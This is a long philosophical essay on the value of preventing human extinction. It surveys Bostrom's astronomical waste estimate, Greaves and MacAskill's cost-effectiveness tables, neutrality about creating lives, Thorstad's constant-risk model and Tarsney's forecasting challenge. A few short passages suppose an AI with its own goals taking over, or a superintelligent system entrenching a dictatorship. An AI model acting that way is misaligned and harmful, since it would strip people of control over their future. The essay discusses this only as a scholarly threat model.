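Some people will still think the loss is smaller if others exist, perhaps because they value rarity. In 2013 Kahane compared humanity to the remains of an antique statue, which are worth more if few similar statues survive. If rarity adds value in this way, finding other civilisations would reduce our value as well as our share. Kahane seems to drop this idea in his 2021 paper, where he writes that what else exists does not affect a thing's value. Rarity probably matters for some goods. Our extinction would end all music if nobody else in the universe makes it, but only our own music if others do. But a child who dies loses just as much whether or not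 there are children on other planets.

Others reject the additive view. On the average view, the size of humanity's future can matter more if the universe also contains a vast alien population, even though humanity is then a smaller share of the total. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at welfare level 1. Raising them all to level 2 increases the average by 1, while creating new people at level 1.5 increases it by less than 0.5, however many there are, so a large future appears to count for little. But if ten trillion aliens also live at level 1, whatever we do, raising the ten billion people to level 2 increases the overall average by only about 0.001. Creating a trillion new people at level 1.5 increases it by about 0.045, which makes it much the better choice.

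Tarsney and Thomas prove that, in general, with enough unaffected lives in the background, the average view ranks outcomes almost as an additive view would, counting a new life as good if it is better than the background average. Past people and the Earth's vast numbers of animals count as background too, so it need not include aliens. But if the aliens lived at level 2, a trillion new people at level 1.5 would lower the average, and the average view would count the new people's existence as bad. It is hard to believe that whether humanity's survival is good or bad depends on how happy strangers in another galaxy are, which seems a good reason to doubt the average view.

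On an additive view, human extinction could be a smaller loss if another civilisation took our place. If aliens settled the region of space that we would have settled, and created 90 units of value where we would have created 100, the net loss would be 10. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the hypothesis that little value would be lost if humanity never settled space. It argues that, if this is true, preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons has much less long-term value, and the priorities within AI safety also change. But this applies only to aliens who could reach our part of the universe. Another reader of Kahane's post pointed out that, because space is expanding, galaxies beyond a certain distance will always be out of reach.

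### Williams on the cosmic point of view

Bernard Williams thought that questions about cosmic significance are confused. In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), he observes that almost everyone in the Renaissance believed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some thought us the most perfect of creatures and Martin Luther thought us wretchedly fallen, but both views assumed a cosmic scale of importance on which humans had a place. People who now call us cosmically insignificant still assume this scale, but put us at the bottom. Williams thinks that no such scale exists, and that human activities can matter or fail to matter only from our own point of view, from which they matter a great deal.

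Kahane answers that Williams has confused where value comes from with how much of the world we consider. Even if value comes from human attitudes, we can still apply it to everything there is, just as someone who thinks mathematics is a human invention can still calculate the age of the universe. And if there is no objective value, a universe the size of a matchbox would have none either, so its absence can't be why a *large* universe makes people feel small.

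Kahane seems to be right that it makes sense to consider everything at once. But Williams also doubts that anyone should try to live by such a view. He thinks that taking in all the suffering in the world as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet. In his view, we can stay sane only if we do not care equally about everything. So even if he accepted that someone might add up all the value in the universe, he could still deny that human beings should base their decisions on the total.

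If we are alone, this disagreement has little practical effect. Kahane accepts that the cosmic standpoint would then largely overlap with our ordinary concerns, and Williams thinks people can reasonably give special consideration to human beings just because they are human. But Kahane thinks our extinction would matter less if there were other civilisations, whereas on Williams's view it would matter to us just as much.

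Someone who adds up value impartially could regard an equally good alien civilisation as full compensation for the loss of humanity's future. Williams imagines kindly and reasonable aliens who offer to cure us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He treats "Stand up for human beings" as an intelligible ethical reason to resist them. People who feel this loyalty to humanity could regard its end as a terrible loss even if the universe were no worse without us.

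## Bostrom's count of the lives lost by delay and extinction

Kahane's argument for preventing extinction works however few people are still to come, but a better-known argument, from Bostrom (2003), relies on how many there could be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many lives humanity loses for each second it delays settling space. He then argues that settling space at all matters far more than doing it soon.

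### How Bostrom counts the lives

Stars are constantly giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. An earlier paper that Bostrom cites put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives or more (a 1 followed by 46 zeros) for every century of delay. Bostrom thinks this figure assumes too much, because no known technology comes close to using all of that energy. His own estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours:

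1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
2. A planet-sized computer that drew its power from one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Nobody can build one yet, but researchers have outlined how it might work.
3. Computers around all the stars could therefore perform 10⁵⁵ operations a second.
4. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating its surroundings adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time.

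If each of them lives for about a century, a century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century contains roughly three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom also gives a lower figure for biological humans only. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives, over a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived. He says the exact numbers don't matter, because even the lowest estimate is huge. He counts only one supercluster because other civilisations would be more likely to have settled part of a larger region before we arrived.

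The higher figure depends on the assumption that simulated minds would be about the size of ours. A contributor to the LessWrong page *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* is uneasy about basing such estimates on small, short-lived creatures like humans. The same computers could perhaps run either a vast number of human-sized minds or a few enormous ones, and nobody knows which would be worth more. So even if we knew exactly how much computing power was available, we would not know how valuable the future could be.

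### Why safety outweighs speed

On these numbers, settling space one second sooner would add about 10²⁹ lives, which no ordinary charity could match. Bostrom still gives priority to reducing existential risk, because humanity might never settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

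Bostrom doesn't spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce the same amount of value every year for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, and raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% would make up for it. If the chance is lower to begin with, the same one-point increase makes up for a longer delay. Going from 49% to 50% raises the expected total by about 2%, which offsets a delay of about twenty million years.

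This comparison depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people are alive at any one time. The answer is ten million years whether the supercluster holds 10³⁸ people or ten billion, because the same number multiplies both sides. If the future lasts a thousand years instead of a billion, the same percentage point is worth a delay of only ten years. The number of people matters when someone compares safety work with a different sort of project, such as preventing malaria.

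Bostrom slightly overstates his conclusion when he says that even the smallest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on the timing. On the same assumptions, raising that chance by one in a trillion is worth a delay of only about nine hours. He limits the conclusion to people who count future lives. Someone who counts only people now alive has a reason to hurry, because many of them would die of old age during a delay.

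The philosopher Toby Ord compares speed and safety more generally in a chapter of Greaves and colleagues' *Essays on Longtermism*, and he summarises the chapter in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). Ord draws a curve showing how much value humanity produces at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year moves the curve one year to the left. The benefit of preventing a catastrophe grows with the length of the future, but the benefit of advancing progress does not. Ord finds that faster progress does harm if it also brings humanity's end a year closer, because people skip a year of history and get nothing in return.

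### How the number becomes a value

Bostrom moves from size to value when he writes that, for a utilitarian, losing so many potential lives means "a correspondingly huge loss of potential value". He assumes that the lives would be worthwhile, and calls this "a weak assumption". Most people think that lives today are typically worth living, and a civilisation that could settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum that a good life requires.

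Bostrom allows for views on which meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as well as pleasure, help make a life worthwhile. Some of what makes a life meaningful can therefore enter his calculation as a kind of value. But he requires value to be "aggregative", which means that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy. He also requires it to count equally whenever it occurs.

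As in the formula for the gain, the lost lives are worth nothing if they are neutral on average. If they are bad on average, delay does good and reducing the risk of extinction does harm. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would then do as much harm as a ten-million-year delay would do good, so the comparison between them still holds.

Dropping the requirement that value be aggregative has a more uneven effect. If the total value of the world has a limit, for example, most of the reason to hurry disappears, but a strong reason to survive remains. Suppose the limit is 100, and that a hundred billion good lives bring the total to 50 and a trillion bring it to 91. All the lives after that, even 10³⁸ of them, can add only the last 9. A century's delay would then lose almost no value, because so many other people would live later. But if humanity died out after its first hundred billion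 good lives, it would still lose half of all the value it could have had. A limit also makes the difference between a large future and an astronomical one much less important.

Bostrom accepts that some goods might have a limit. Once there are enough people, for example, new ones might add little to the variety of human life. But he argues that his conclusion needs only some significant part of what is good to keep increasing as the number of people grows.

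The condition about time is harder to relax. If value counts for 1% less with each year that passes, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th of a life today. Even if people somehow filled the supercluster within ten thousand years, the 10³⁸ lives in the following century would together count for less than one life today. With this discount, raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% would justify a delay of one year instead of ten million years.

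Bostrom says his conclusion could survive discounting only at an extremely low rate. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate would defeat their version of the argument. They report that moral philosophers almost universally reject discounting welfare merely because it is in the future. Economists are more divided, and in one survey 38% of those expert on the subject agreed with the philosophers. The philosophers seem to be right. If a child steps on Parfit's broken glass in a thousand years, the cut will hurt as much as it would today. It can be reasonable to count the distant future for less because nobody may be alive then, but that is a judgment about probability and gives no reason to think a later life is worth less.

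### Greaves and MacAskill's estimates

In the 2021 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill take estimates of the number of future lives from Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*:

| Where people live | Without digital minds | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives depends mostly on the largest population given a non-negligible probability. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the figure, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They are somewhat sympathetic to the worry that tiny chances of speculative scenarios drive the result, so they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which is equivalent to ten billion lives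 a century on Earth for a million years.

The next table gives their estimates of how many lives $100 would save, or the equivalent. The figure for bednets was 0.025.

| What the $100 pays for | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

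Whether work on asteroids is better than distributing bednets depends on the size of the future. On the lowest estimate of that size, asteroid work is much worse than bednets and pandemic work is slightly worse, but AI safety work is still 4,000 times better. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds because Greaves and MacAskill think that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely and that money would do a lot to prevent it.

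Those are also the least certain numbers in the table. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody has hard quantitative evidence about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they rely on surveys of experts and their own judgement. They calculate that if 10¹⁴ lives are to come, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They think this combination of numbers is unreasonable, but accept that others disagree. Their argument also depends crucially on the neglect of AI safety. In 2021 only one major foundation made it a priority, and it was spending less than $30 million a year. As more money goes into the field, each further $100 will probably achieve less.

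An AI catastrophe, unlike an asteroid, might leave the future full of beings whose welfare matters. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. An AI with its own goals could take over, or a dictator could use a superintelligent system to crush all opposition, then hand power to an AI that shares his ideology. An AI does not age and can copy itself, so either regime might last as long as civilisation does.

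AI safety could therefore be worthwhile even if the average future life were bad, but this does not justify the figures in the bottom row of the table. Greaves and MacAskill get those figures by treating an AI catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction, and extinction as the loss of a vast number of good lives. Someone who thinks the average future life will be neutral can't use the figure of a trillion lives for $100. That person would need to know how much better the future would be under humans than under the AI or the dictator, which Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate.

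### Whether new lives make the world better

Some critics share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objected in 2022 that if it is right, longtermists' mathematics rests on a mistake. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that neutrality is much harder to accept than it looks.

The first difficulty is defining "neutral". Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 4 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding her at level 5. Then the two worlds that contain her must be equally good, even though she is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off. To avoid this result, defenders of neutrality say that worlds with and without the extra person are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. For example, someone might think that neither a job in Paris nor a job in Rome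 is better, and still think so after the Paris employer offers an extra €10 a month. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made the Paris job better.

The economist and philosopher John Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out other changes. Steele illustrates this with an example from Wlodek Rabinowicz (names added here). Ann and Ben already exist, and Cleo might be born.

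| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never born |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never born |

Neutrality about Cleo's existence implies that F is not worse than D, even though Ben is worse off in F and the only other difference is that Cleo exists. E is D with Cleo added, so by neutrality E is not worse than D. F is better than E, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. If F were worse than D, E would be even worse, which neutrality rules out. Cleo's existence therefore offsets Ben's loss, although one might expect a view that is neutral about her existence to rank F below D.

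The same reasoning also leaves gains uncounted. Ben is better off in E than in G, and nobody is worse off. But F is G with Cleo added, so F is not better than G. Since E is worse than F, E is not better than G either.

Steele applies this to the future of humanity. If we combine neutrality with the total view for populations of the same size, enough extra lives can offset any loss to people now alive, even if the new lives are barely worth living. Here "offset" means only that the result is not worse. On the total view, enough new lives would make the sacrifice an improvement, which gives people a reason to make it. Neutrality gives them no such reason, so it does weaken the case for longtermism. Its drawback is that it also doesn't imply that the sacrifice would make things worse, which Setiya presumably wants to say.

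The loss of gains is more disturbing. Setiya compares world peace, the death of 99% of the world's people, and human extinction. He says that many people see a greater gap between the first two than between the last two, while longtermists think the reverse. Neutrality supports him to some extent, since it probably makes the last two incommensurable. But Steele points out that it probably makes world peace and extinction incommensurable too, in which case it doesn't imply that world peace would be better than the death of everyone on Earth. Broome finds a similar problem with climate change, which will probably have a large effect on how many people are born. Neutrality therefore implies that climate change is probably neutral instead of bad. These results seem a strong reason to reject neutrality as a way of ranking whole worlds, though someone could still hold that we owe more to existing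 people than to possible ones.

Longtermists might sometimes agree with Setiya about the two gaps. They think extinction is so much worse than the death of 99% because they expect the survivors' descendants to restore the population. In Tremlett's thread, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who wrote another chapter of the 2025 volume, report that under standard population models, the population might not recover. If it stayed at 1% of its former size, the first disaster would prevent 99% of future lives, and extinction would prevent only the remaining 1%.

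A milder kind of neutrality applies only to lives within a range, such as those between level 0 and level 10. Adding lives above the range makes the world better. A very good future could then have enormous value, but Bostrom's assumption would no longer be weak. Adding lives that are only just worth living would be neutral, so future people's lives would have to be above the range.

Greaves and MacAskill think their argument about AI avoids most disputes about new lives, because there will be a large population whether or not AI takes over. But they say this requires a population of "roughly fixed" size. If a human civilisation would contain many more people than one under AI control, neutrality about the extra people could cancel out the benefit of keeping humans in charge.

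Steele concludes that people who want to resist longtermists' demands should instead dispute the factual assumptions, such as whether our choices have large effects on the distant future. The arithmetic is easy to challenge in this way, because with an expected 10¹⁴ future lives, the benefit of pandemic work is already slightly less than that of bednets.

### Whether the future would be good

Even if creating good lives makes the world better, future lives might not be good. Mogensen (2023) discusses this possibility at length in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, part of which became the chapter "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?" in the 2025 volume. He observes that the deaths of billions of people can't be all that makes extinction terrible, because billions will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. But if humanity survives, other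 people will live after them, so the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on whether it is good that those later people live.

Mogensen compares two possible worlds with the same past, one in which humanity dies out by a certain date and one in which it does not. Arthur Schopenhauer was addressing a different question when he remarked that the Earth would have been better off as lifeless as the moon. Someone could agree with him about history so far and still want humanity to survive, because the best part of history may still be ahead.

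Supporters of survival often describe what humanity could achieve. Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Ord says he is describing humanity's potential, not predicting what will happen. Mogensen replies that pessimists can agree about the potential and still predict that people will waste it.

This is a good reason not to treat Bostrom's count as a forecast, but an argument from expected value doesn't need certainty. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the average future life is worth 50 units and a 30% chance that it is worth −50. The expected average is 20, so survival is still worth a great deal. But a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a good one. With a 90% chance of 50 units and a 10% chance of −500, the expected average is −5.

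The usual reply to pessimists is that future people will have both the means and the motive to make their lives good. Bostrom addresses the means when he says that an advanced civilisation could provide decent conditions. As for the motive, nearly everyone wants a good life for themselves and their children, and very few people want others to suffer for its own sake. If technology gives people more control over their circumstances, they should mostly use it to prevent disease, pain and poverty. This is a good reason for optimism about people who have some power over their own lives.

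It is a much weaker reason for optimism about beings who have no such power. Farmers already have the means to give chickens and pigs decent lives, but customers want cheap meat. In Tremlett's thread, the philosopher Heather Browning describes a chapter she wrote with Walter Veit about animals and longtermism. Humans kill more animals each year than the number of people who have ever lived, and many animals suffer a great deal, on farms and in the wild. Browning and Veit argue that animals' interests are likely to outweigh humans' interests in any calculation about the long-term future, unless animal welfare counts for implausibly little.

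The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, also lists a "divergence of patiency and agency" among the considerations that bear on the value of the future, meaning that the beings who can suffer may not be the ones who make the decisions.

It is far from obvious that animals would be better off in the long run if humans died out, though some people conclude that they would. The philosopher Paul Taylor suggested that the rest of the living world would probably respond to our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!" But Mogensen points out that if an engineered pandemic killed all humans, most other animals would probably survive. Factory farming would end, but wild animals would go on starving and eating one another, with no people left who might one day learn to help them.

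Digital minds make the reply about means and motives even more uncertain. On Bostrom's figures, the supercluster could support a quadrillion simulated people for every biological one, so almost all the value of that future would depend on how the simulated people lived. If they governed themselves, they would have as much reason as we do to make their lives go well. But Mogensen reports a worry that humans might treat digital minds mainly as tools, as they now treat farm animals. People could also copy these minds easily, which would multiply either happiness or misery. So Bostrom's assumption that future lives would be worthwhile seems a small one for the ten billion biological people around each star, but a much larger one for the simulated people who make up nearly all of his total.

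A further objection would apply even if most future lives were wonderful. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) sets out an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of happiness can compensate for it. One of its main premises is that a large enough number of slightly bad lives is not always worse than a population in terrible agony. The conclusion is hard to accept, since it seems to imply that one life of such suffering could outweigh the happiness of a whole galaxy. If it is true, though, the average value of a life is a poor guide to the value of the future. Even if only one life in a trillion contained suffering of this kind, a century in Bostrom's supercluster would include 10²⁶ such lives.

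In a December 2025 interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen takes the arguments for welcoming extinction seriously but thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

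## How continuing risk shrinks the expected future

Even if future lives would be good, surviving one danger doesn't make anyone safe from the next. Removing a tumour may give a patient forty more years if she is otherwise healthy, but only a few months if her heart is about to fail. The philosopher David Thorstad applies similar reasoning to humanity in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He lets his opponents use expected value and count future lives in full, but argues that anyone who thinks extinction is likely should expect a short future, and so has less to gain by preventing extinction now.

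### The same risk in every century

Thorstad starts with a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value follows extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. This century therefore contributes v × (1 − r) to the expected total, the next contributes v × (1 − r)², and the whole series adds up to

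**expected future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r**

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate for extinction at a 2008 conference in Oxford was 19%. If the risk in each century, r, stays at 20%, the expected future is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four centuries. If r stays at 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

If someone removed all of this century's risk without changing any later risk, this century would contribute its full value, and the future after it would be worth whatever the formula gives.

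| Risk in each century | Expected future now | Expected future with no risk this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 5v | v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 1,000v | v |

The gain is the same because the larger the risk the project removes, the proportionally less value it protects. At 20%, it protects five centuries' worth of value, and 20% of 5v is v. At 0.1%, it protects a thousand centuries' worth, and 0.1% of 1,000v is also v. Cutting only this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v, so it can never add more than v. Halving the risk, for example, adds half a century's value whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

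Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so comparing equal reductions in percentage points might be fairer. But this further weakens the case for reducing the risk made by people who think it is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

Cutting this century's risk by one trillionth of its size would add a trillionth of a century's value. If a century contains eight billion lives, that is worth less than a hundredth of one life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

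AI safety can still be worth funding. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, which allowed for a million more years, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives. If constant risk leaves only five centuries' worth of lives to protect, the same $100 saves 0.05 lives, which is 2,000 times fewer but still twice the figure for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill also assumed that the risk from AI this century is only 0.1%. If it is 10%, half of the 20% total, and $1 billion still prevents one such catastrophe in a hundred, $100 saves five lives. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today, and disputes only that its value is astronomical.

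Reducing the risk in later centuries as well as this one adds little value unless the reduction is large. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century adds only five-ninths of v. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every century adds 45v, but Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

### If later centuries are worth more

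Later centuries might have more people, with better lives, so Thorstad tries versions of the model in which the Nth century is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as the present one. The N³ version would roughly fit a civilisation that spread through space at a steady speed in all directions, since its volume would grow with the cube of time. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

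| Value of the Nth century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes safety work more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity will almost certainly die out before the most valuable centuries arrive.

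Exponential growth in value can offset even a high risk. If the risk is 20% per century and each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, the expected total value has no limit. Thorstad thinks such growth could not continue forever. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that Elon Musk is over a million times richer than he is, but not necessarily a million times better off.

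Even if the risk stays high, a single large jump in population would be enough to make the expected number of future lives astronomical. On Bostrom's figures, a computer powered by one star could run 10²⁵ simulated people. Suppose humanity builds one around the Sun five centuries from now, and the risk stays at 20% per century. Removing this century's risk would then add more than 10²⁴ lives in expectation. Reaching such a figure requires assuming that digital minds will arrive soon and that their lives will count as ours do.

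### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the "time of perils" hypothesis is the best way to reconcile a high risk now with an astronomical value for reducing it. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought civilisations might gain the power to destroy themselves before they learned to control it. On this hypothesis, the risk is high now, but if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

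Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, and each century we survive is worth v. If we survive this century, the later ones have an expected value of 9,999v, which brings the total to 10,000v. Removing this century's 20% risk therefore adds 2,000v. It would add only v if the risk were also 20% in every later century.

The gain is much smaller if the dangerous period lasts longer. In the next table, the risk is 20% a century until the period ends, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth.

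| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but will probably live a long and happy life if she survives until Monday. She should spend a great deal on staying alive. If the danger lasted for a year instead, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time she had. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving fifty centuries is about one in 70,000.

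He also doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. This suggests that the risk will rise, so anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that unity would have a limited effect. A country with a twentieth of the world's people already has a reason to protect its own people, so joining a world government would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to that country.

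Settling space would reduce the risk from asteroids, which are unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 over the next century, so removing them would barely change the total risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best. As societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the dangers people fear most, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology rather than consumption. Research into safety can also be dangerous, since tools that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And countries may spend too little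 on safety because each would prefer the others to pay.

### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Many people who worry about AI also expect it to end the time of perils. *Charting the precipice*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets out their reasoning. Aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals fit with human values, would not itself be a threat, and it could stop misaligned systems from taking over. It might also prevent engineered pandemics and help people settle other planets. On this view, getting AI right would get humanity through one dangerous century and make later centuries safe too.

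Thorstad leaves the AI argument out of his paper because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle there. This is a large gap, since it is the argument that matters most to people who work on AI safety.

Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the full argument may need. For example, aligned AI must be able to handle every other serious risk, including those not yet thought of. It must stay aligned indefinitely and must never come under a malicious group's control. People might also have to give up some freedom in return for protection. If the argument needed all 18, and each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about one in 260,000. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

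Rethink Priorities points out that these figures are only illustrations, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are related. For instance, an AI that could prevent every engineered pandemic could probably also stop a misaligned rival. The organisation still thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability.

### Whether a small chance is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that even a low probability of risk falling sharply may be enough. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%, removing this century's risk adds about 21v in expectation. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance. A chance of one in 2,000 would still add as much as removing the risk does in Thorstad's simple model, but a chance of one in a million would add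 only 0.002v.

An earlier version of Thorstad's paper called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and the later one calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell replies that neither claim shows that the expected stakes are low, just as people sensibly insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen. He says Thorstad would have to show that the chance of a long, safe future is negligible. Chappell does allow that a comparable chance of an equally bad outcome could cancel out the good one.

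Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes and give it a small probability. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true.

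The form of the time of perils hypothesis that supports the largest estimates combines four claims: that the risk is now something like 10% or 20% a century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

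He adds that longtermists weaken their case each time they reply in this way, because the small probabilities multiply. If the case needs the risk to fall, the population to be vast and a disputed moral theory to be true, and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance of all three is one in a million.

In the comments below Thorstad's post, Chappell protests that he was explaining how expected value works, not arguing for any particular probability. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols, and denies that Thorstad's starting assumptions should be accepted by default. Thorstad has called the idea that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", a reaction Chappell considers a failure of imagination. Thorstad replies that his academic readers already understand expected value, and that he left them to decide how improbable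 the hypothesis is.

Chappell seems right that "probably false" is not enough, and Thorstad seems right that even a 1% probability needs an argument. David Mathers, another commenter, offers part of one. People generally don't want humanity to die out, and will probably try to prevent it for as long as they exist, whereas hardly anyone will ever want endless carols. Wanting to survive doesn't guarantee survival, but it is a good reason to give the two scenarios very different probabilities.

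A reader of Chappell's post raised the subtler objection that a very long future requires an extremely low risk in most later centuries, and predicting this may also be overconfident. The reader withdrew the objection after working out that the expected future could still be unlimited if the risk fell slowly, to about 1 in N in the Nth century. This is true, but the expected length grows very slowly. The chance of surviving N centuries would then be about 1 in N, and adding up those chances over a billion years gives only about 17 centuries. If the Nth century is also worth N times as much as this one, the expected value over the same period is ten million v.

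### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even if humanity lasts, what people do today may have no predictable effect on its future. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that experts are poor at forecasting politics and economics even a few years ahead, and that there are hardly any examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions over centuries. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of knowledge rather than power. Someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of exact instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to obey.

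To see how much this matters, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spent on public health programmes, it would provide 10,000 healthy years of life. Spent on reducing existential risk, he assumes it would have a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing humanity from dying out in the next thousand years. He gets this figure by supposing that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. Tarsney thinks the true figure is probably much higher, but he wants to use assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism.

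Later events could cancel the benefit. A war might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from space and taken its place. In either case, it would no longer matter whether the $1 million had worked. If such events happen at a constant rate of k a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−kt), which gives

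**expected benefit = chance of making a difference × the sum, over all later years, of (that year's value × e^(−kt))**

The value of each year depends on whether people leave the Earth. In one version, they spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star. Reducing existential risk is then better than public health if the chance of a cancelling event is below about 1.3% each century (k = 0.000135). In the other version, about six billion people live on Earth for up to 500 million years, and the chance has to be below about one in 800,000 each century. A risk of 20% a century that continues after the first thousand years is far above both limits.

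These thresholds depend heavily on the other numbers. If spending $1 million had a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, and the Earth held a hundred times as much value as it does now, reducing existential risk would still be the better option even with a 45% chance of a cancelling event each century.

Nobody knows the right numbers, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities, much as Chappell recommends. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle space, and if they do, a one in a thousand chance that cancelling events will happen no more than once in a million years on average. Those chances are enough to make the expected benefit at least 47 times that of public health. Tarsney concludes that the problem of prediction is serious but probably not fatal to longtermism, but he is uneasy about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which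 critics call fanaticism. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. If a cancelling event happens about once every 100,000 years, nearly all the expected benefit comes within the next million years or so.

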